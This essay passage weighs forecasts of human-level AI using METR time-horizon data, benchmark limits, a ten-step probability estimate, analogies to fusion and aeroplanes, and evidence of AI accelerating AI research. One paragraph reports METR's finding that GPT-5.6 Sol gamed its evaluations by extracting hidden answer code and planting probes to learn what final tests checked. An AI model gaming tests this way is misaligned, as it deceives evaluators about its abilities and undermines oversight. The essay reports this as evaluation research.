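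If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about two and a half years after. Each further nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, would add about 15 months, much as Karpathy found with driverless cars. These delays are long for a business that wants to replace its staff, but short compared with fusion's.

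One reader of tdo's post took the 25-minute figure as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, which forecast an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed the same, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours, and AI passed four hours around June 2026. The reader would then have been right that AI would miss the forecast date, but it missed by only about five months.

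### What the tests leave out

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid programs in its early submissions to find out what the final test would check.

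Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software tailored to OpenAI's models but 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organizers use to compare companies. The organizers also said that a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI, because real-world problems are more open-ended than their puzzles. Sarma and colleagues find that leading models often come close to the maximum score on a test within two years of its release, and that the questions are sometimes in the models' training data.

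A more serious gap is judgment. METR's November update included tasks whose answers a computer could not check. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

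The short trial cycle helps less with judgment. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which works because a computer can check millions of attempts quickly. But it may take months or years to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, so the trial cycle for that skill could be closer to a tokamak's than to a solar cell's. If human-level AI depends on such skills, and models don't pick them up from coding and mathematics, recent progress is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

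*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success also grew much more slowly than the chart would predict. He attributes the gap to tests that include only tasks a computer can mark. But employees may have given the models messier work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models are especially popular with programmers.

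AI models can score well on tests without being very useful in real work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

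Like fusion's triple product, the time horizon has risen quickly without measuring everything that the final goal requires. This parallel is a reason to doubt forecasts of human-level AI that simply extend the time-horizon trend. It gives little reason to doubt that AI is useful, because a model that can do half of a programmer's tasks may be worth a lot to the programmer, while a plasma at half of breakeven is worth nothing to a power company.

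### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) makes one of the most detailed cases for a long wait. It estimates the chance that by 2043 companies will be using, on a large scale, AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It lists ten things that must all happen by then and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

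| Step | Chance | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots become cheap and common | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry makes enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
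| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and ten at 93% give 48%, although it might be hard to say whether a particular step deserves 80% or 93%. The method works only if each probability fully accounts for the success of the earlier steps. They say they did this, and they raised their estimates for building chip factories and power plants accordingly. But they still doubted that AI would speed up progress in chips. If AI that learns faster than people exists by 2035, it would presumably also help engineers with the chips and robots, which would make several later steps more likely.

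The list is still useful because it shows how much has to go right before AI can do most of the world's work, and how many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. It is less relevant to AI that matches humans at mental work, which doesn't need robots and would exist even if it cost $200 an hour. Someone who accepts only the first two steps as necessary gets 24% from the same figures.

Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders was hostile to AI, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They also gave their forecasting records. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer predicted that Level 4 driverless cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. He counts this prediction as a success, but Waymo's Phoenix service had opened to the public in 2020.

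### Aeroplanes and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares modern AI to aeroplanes and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel and kept improving for a century, but no improvement to them would have got anyone to the Moon. Reaching the Moon took rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence will be to build.

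Brooks's analogy explains how AI companies could have enormous sales and rising test scores while human-level AI is still far off, but it isn't evidence that they are in that position. Brooks admits that he chose it to fit a belief he already held. One of his readers objected that there is nothing between the Earth and the Moon, whereas AI researchers can build useful parts of a mind along the way and learn from them.

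Yann LeCun also thinks that AI needs a different design, because he doubts that a system trained mainly on text can understand the physical world. Gary Marcus argues that language models still make things up and fail on problems unlike those they have seen. METR's results on judgment give both views some support. But needing a new idea doesn't necessarily mean a long wait. Brooks predicted in 2018 that AI's next big thing would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that somebody had already published the key paper. He was right, though he didn't foresee that it would be language models. The paper had appeared in June 2017, and ChatGPT followed five and a half years later.

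Brooks is more specific about robots, whose dexterity he expects to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If he is right, AI will not be doing the work of plumbers or nurses in ten years. That would delay the "every occupation" date in the surveys but would not prevent AI from doing most mental work.

Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents could not learn continually on the job or use a computer well enough. Computer use has since improved, and a tester who disliked other parts of GPT-6.2 was very impressed by it. Marcus accepts an estimate of five to ten years. Two of the best-known doubters of the industry's dates thus expect AGI by around 2036, about 25 years earlier than AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence. The definitions differ, but the expected date has moved earlier, whereas in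 the joke about fusion it keeps receding.

Some forecasts by both AI sceptics and enthusiasts have been wrong. One sceptic wrote in 2025 that language models were mostly an economic disappointment, and expected no rapid improvement at tasks that take an AI many steps on a computer. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, largely because of a tool that writes software this way. The sceptic's main prediction, that there would be no AGI within seven years, is still open. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, an enthusiast, expected AI to outperform radiologists within five years and said hospitals should stop training them, but radiologists are still in demand.

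### AI that does AI research

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and by late 2026 there was some evidence that it does. In November METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which had given it unusual access. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The speed-up is clear only when unreleased models are included.

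The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace in September, although it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times around then.

The doubling warrants caution. It was measured with an index that combines scores from many tests, so the index misses whatever those tests miss. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it.

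Even a real doubling would not necessarily lead to an explosion. Each improvement in AI makes research faster, but it may also leave harder problems for the next step:

time for next step = time for last step × (how much harder ÷ how much faster)

If each step makes research 50% faster and the next step is 20% harder, every step takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, any number of steps fit into five years, which is an intelligence explosion. If research gets only 20% faster while the problems get 50% harder, every step takes 25% longer than the last and progress slows even though AI is helping. METR's factor of two measures how fast research was going in 2026, which isn't enough to determine which of these patterns the research is following.

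Judgment could also limit the speed-up. Suppose a share j of research time goes on decisions that only people can make well, and AI makes the rest s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (j + (1 − j) ÷ s)

If people's decisions take up a quarter of the time, AI has to do everything else three times as fast to double the overall pace. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the pace would only quadruple. To go further, AI would have to get better at choosing research directions and designing useful tests, but METR's staff rejected every test that the models designed.

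Even without an intelligence explosion, research that stayed twice as fast would matter a great deal, because work that would have taken 18 years at the old pace would take nine.
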